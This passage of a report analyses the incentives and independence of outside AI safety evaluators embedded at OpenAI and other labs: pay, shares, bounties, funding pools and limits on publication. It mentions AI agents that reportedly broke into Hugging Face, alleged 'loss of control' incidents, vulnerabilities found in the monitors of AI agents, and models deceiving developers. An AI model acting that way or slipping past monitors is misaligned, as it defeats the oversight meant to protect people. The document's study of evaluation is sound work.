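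|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which employees they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor for it | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
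| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

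Apollo's six-person team will publish two reports. It can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

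California has begun to regulate evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require embedded evaluators at companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law.

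### How far the older evidence carries over

The studies of auditors, examiners, loan officers and injured workers did not measure gaming by AI safety evaluators, so anything they suggest about these evaluators is an inference.

AI evaluators are few compared with these other groups, so a researcher could not look for a threshold effect in their reports as Dee and colleagues did in 1.6 million exams. Many also seem strongly committed to AI safety, and some have given up the chance of valuable shares to work for a nonprofit. This should make outright falsification less common, although commitment to a goal did not stop New York's teachers from raising their students' marks.

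Two other differences make gaming harder to detect in AI safety. A second team in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney gas, but two careful evaluators may disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous, and no measurement can settle it. The most serious harms are also rare, so an evaluator might have only one important finding to suppress in several years, and random checks would probably miss it.

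### Paying for flaws, or for few incidents

In 2025 OpenAI launched a $500,000 contest in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. A bounty, a similar incentive, pays a set amount for each confirmed flaw. Medicare's recovery auditors, who earned a share of what they found, are probably the best guide to how people would respond to these incentives. They saved Medicare money, but hospitals complained that the auditors concentrated on debatable, expensive cases.

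Testers paid by bounty would likewise have a reason to concentrate on whatever pays best for their time. Suppose each confirmed flaw earns $2,000. A tester who can find a crude way around the safeguards in five hours earns $400 an hour. Investigating whether the model hides its intentions might take 100 hours and have a 10 per cent chance of finding anything, so the tester would earn an average of $2 an hour. For this investigation to pay as well per hour, the company would have to offer $400,000 for a confirmed finding, which is most of the budget of OpenAI's contest.

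False claims about flaws in AI systems are easier to reject than false claims in disputed hospital bills, because a tester can often show the company how to reproduce a real flaw. But somebody still has to decide how serious the flaw is, and if the company decides, it has a reason to choose a low rating. A bounty that turns up no flaws is also weak evidence of safety, since testers may have spent their time elsewhere.

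A bonus for few incidents would reward people for having less to report. It is unclear whether any AI company pays its executives or safety staff such a bonus. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, recommends in its guidelines that auditors examine incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Such an audit could reveal these bonuses.

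The closest evidence, from bonuses for low injury counts, shows that many injuries go unrecorded but only weakly suggests that the bonuses are to blame. Companies have an agreed rule for counting a cut that needs stitches but none for counting AI incidents, so AI incidents may be easier to reclassify. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A manager whose bonus depended on having few losses of control would have a reason to classify most of the other 79 as something milder.

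AI incidents can be easier to check afterwards than workplace injuries. If a company keeps complete records of what its AI agents do, outsiders can reread a random sample and look for incidents that managers did not count. An employer has no comparable record of injuries that workers don't report. But a random sample will probably miss the rare incident that matters most, so the outsiders would also need to search the records for signs of serious misbehaviour.

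### Evaluators who run out of time

Under the terms described here, no evaluator is paid per finished report, but a deadline can have some of the same effects as a quota. US patent examiners who had less time granted more patents, partly because granting is the default when an examiner has found no reason to reject an application. An evaluator whose access is about to end has a similar default, which is to report that they found no evidence of dangerous behaviour.

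The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little time evaluators can have. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit were initially given two days to work at OpenAI, and eventually had six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

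The likely form of gaming here is effort diversion. An evaluator with six weeks will tend to choose questions that an existing test can answer in that time, and may postpone the hardest ones indefinitely. But unlike a patent examiner, an evaluator can report that a question remains open. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack disclosed how much they had relied on AI agents, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted their report to look thorough.

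### Cash or shares

The most relevant evidence on employees who own shares comes from Cole and colleagues, who found that loan officers rated the same loans as less risky when their pay rewarded approval. An evaluator who owns shares might similarly come to believe that a model is safe, without deciding to hide anything. They might choose tests that the model is likely to pass, or treat a worrying result as a fault in the test.

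Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of shares in a company and thinks that an alarming report would delay a release and reduce the share price by 5 per cent. Reporting would then cost the evaluator $100,000. Suppose also that a disaster caused by releasing a dangerous model would reduce the share price by 80 per cent. If the evaluator thinks the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent, the expected loss from staying silent is 1.6 per cent of the shares' value, or $32,000. The evaluator therefore expects to be $68,000 better off by staying silent. Reporting would be the better financial choice only if the evaluator thought the chance of a disaster was above 6.25 per cent (5/80).

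Almost anyone would consider a 2 per cent chance of killing many people far too high, but the evaluator's shares can't lose more than their whole value, however many people die. Unlike one bad loan, which hardly affects a bank's profits, one evaluator's report could delay an AI company's most important product.

Scholl therefore proposed that companies pay their risk evaluators in cash. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher now at METR, agreed that this would be ideal, but he also set out what he considered the strongest objection, without necessarily accepting it. If evaluators own shares and still recommend a decision that would make those shares less valuable, their colleagues can see that they mean it. Colleagues may also be more willing to accept a costly decision from people who have the same stake in the company as they do.

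Scholl was concerned about whether anyone gives a warning, but the objection only addresses whether anyone listens to it. A company that takes a warning seriously only when the person giving it loses money manages risk poorly, although some companies may work like that. And if owning shares makes most evaluators more optimistic, the company will hear a few very convincing warnings and miss others.

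Cost is a weaker objection. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical employees, 50 of whom evaluate risk, and each earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity with cash would cost $30 million a year for the evaluators, compared with $600 million for all 1,000 employees. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus for its planned public share offering.

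A company could also pay evaluators nothing at first and a large prize if they turned out to be right. This resembles the scoring rules that pay for accuracy, but it would exclude people who need an income in the meantime. It would also pay nothing to evaluators whose warning led the company to prevent a disaster.

Paying evaluators in cash would not remove every reason to be lenient. An employee on a cash salary may still want a promotion, or may not want to be the person who delayed colleagues' work and reduced the value of their shares.

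### When the reward is permission to come back

Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants for their next contract. A consultancy such as Accenture has a similar reason to please an AI company, and its other business with that company could be worth more than the evaluation. Nonprofits that refuse payment still want access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both of California's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they need to be cautious because they hope the companies will invite them back.

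AI evaluators are unlikely to invent measurements, which many of the auditors in Gujarat seem to have done, but they have more opportunity to soften a conclusion or agree to a narrow question. In Bac and Kucuksenel's model, the person under review can pay a supervisor in advance not to look. An AI company can achieve something similar without a bribe by leaving its most worrying model out of the agreement with the evaluator, whose report can still be entirely accurate.

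Because there are few evaluators, an AI company that dropped METR would probably attract unwelcome attention, whereas a plant in Gujarat could quietly replace a strict auditor. But evaluators also have few companies to study. An accountant who loses a client can look for another among thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator who loses access to OpenAI has few alternatives.

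Some evidence suggests that critical findings don't always end an evaluator's relationship with a company. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October it reported that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research had found a number of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR the following month, and Anthropic has been discussing embedded evaluation with METR too. But both companies had invited METR to look for weaknesses they could repair. Concluding that a company should not release a profitable model would test its tolerance more.

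More evaluators could make it riskier for any one of them to hide a problem. The firm in the earlier example, with a $100,000 renewal at stake, gains by hiding a problem unless the chance of exposure is above 96 per cent. Suppose each other group with the same access would independently find and publish the problem half the time. The chance of exposure is then 50 per cent with one other group and 87.5 per cent with three, and it takes five to raise it above 96 per cent.

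More than 200 researchers and evaluators have urged companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees have. OpenAI's programme meets only part of this request. It has four assessors, but they mostly examine different things, so one would often have little chance of noticing what another had left out.

### Who should pay outside evaluators

The same letter sets minimum conditions for independence, according to an earlier report in The Straits Times. AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and evaluators should not accept rewards that depend on their findings. Accenture does not seem to meet the condition about other business.

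Anthropic defends paying Accenture by arguing that the work is important and urgent and that there is no settled system for funding it. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary arrangement. If the alternative is waiting two years for a public fund, evaluators with a conflict of interest may find problems that nobody would otherwise find. But nothing forces a temporary arrangement to end, and Accenture will have more to lose from a change as its evaluation business grows.

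*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period. Anthropic's planned investment of at least $1 billion over five years averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in this proposal, so AI companies could probably afford a bigger fund.

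Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also favours pooled funding. She compares the current system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. A pool would make such shopping harder if the companies did not control who received the money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. If companies could stop contributing after a harsh report, the fund's managers would face the same pressure as an individual evaluator.

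The Gujarat experiment is probably the best evidence for a pool, but it combined central payment with other changes, so it doesn't show that a pool would work alone. A single fund would also have a lot of power over which methods and evaluators survive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

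Evaluators funded by donations avoid direct payment from AI companies, but critics doubt that this makes them independent. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspect those companies. METR's test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

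These connections don't show that any report is wrong. METR refuses gifts from the companies' employees, which removes one direct source of influence but doesn't cover everyone who has invested in an AI company. Donors may also have the opposite bias. Those who give because they think AI is dangerous may be disappointed by a reassuring report, which could give evaluators who rely on them a reason to emphasise risks. Evaluators with different sources of income would be less likely to share the same bias.

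Governments could pay for evaluations or require companies to undergo them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they arrange an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies use to reassure the public without really looking for problems, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent such tests.

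### Whether OpenAI's assessors are independent enough

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

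This restriction could discourage the kind of conversation that revealed what happened in Phoenix and Atlanta, because an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to speak if the employer has to know first. OpenAI also fired three safety employees, who later said they were worried that it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not hired to do one particular job.

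Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve the assessors' staff and decide whom they talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) Transluce says that OpenAI can screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to screen outsiders who will see its most valuable secrets, but it could also use the screening to keep out people it expects to be critical. Mowshowitz calls all four assessors good choices and is glad that the programme exists, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

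OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, the company's head of frontier assurances, called the access deep and said it covered what matters most for assessing important safety claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold information for being unfavourable.

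Control over publication is a problem at other companies too. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

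Removing a trade secret need not change a conclusion, but it can leave readers unable to tell whether the evidence supports it. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its developers, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public, even though OpenAI's staff may already be using the model. The committee would then have to act on evidence that its own organisation's safeguards have failed, which Goodhart observed that authorities are often reluctant to do.

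Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It also intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access. The details of that assessment are not final, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI to agree to the second assessment.
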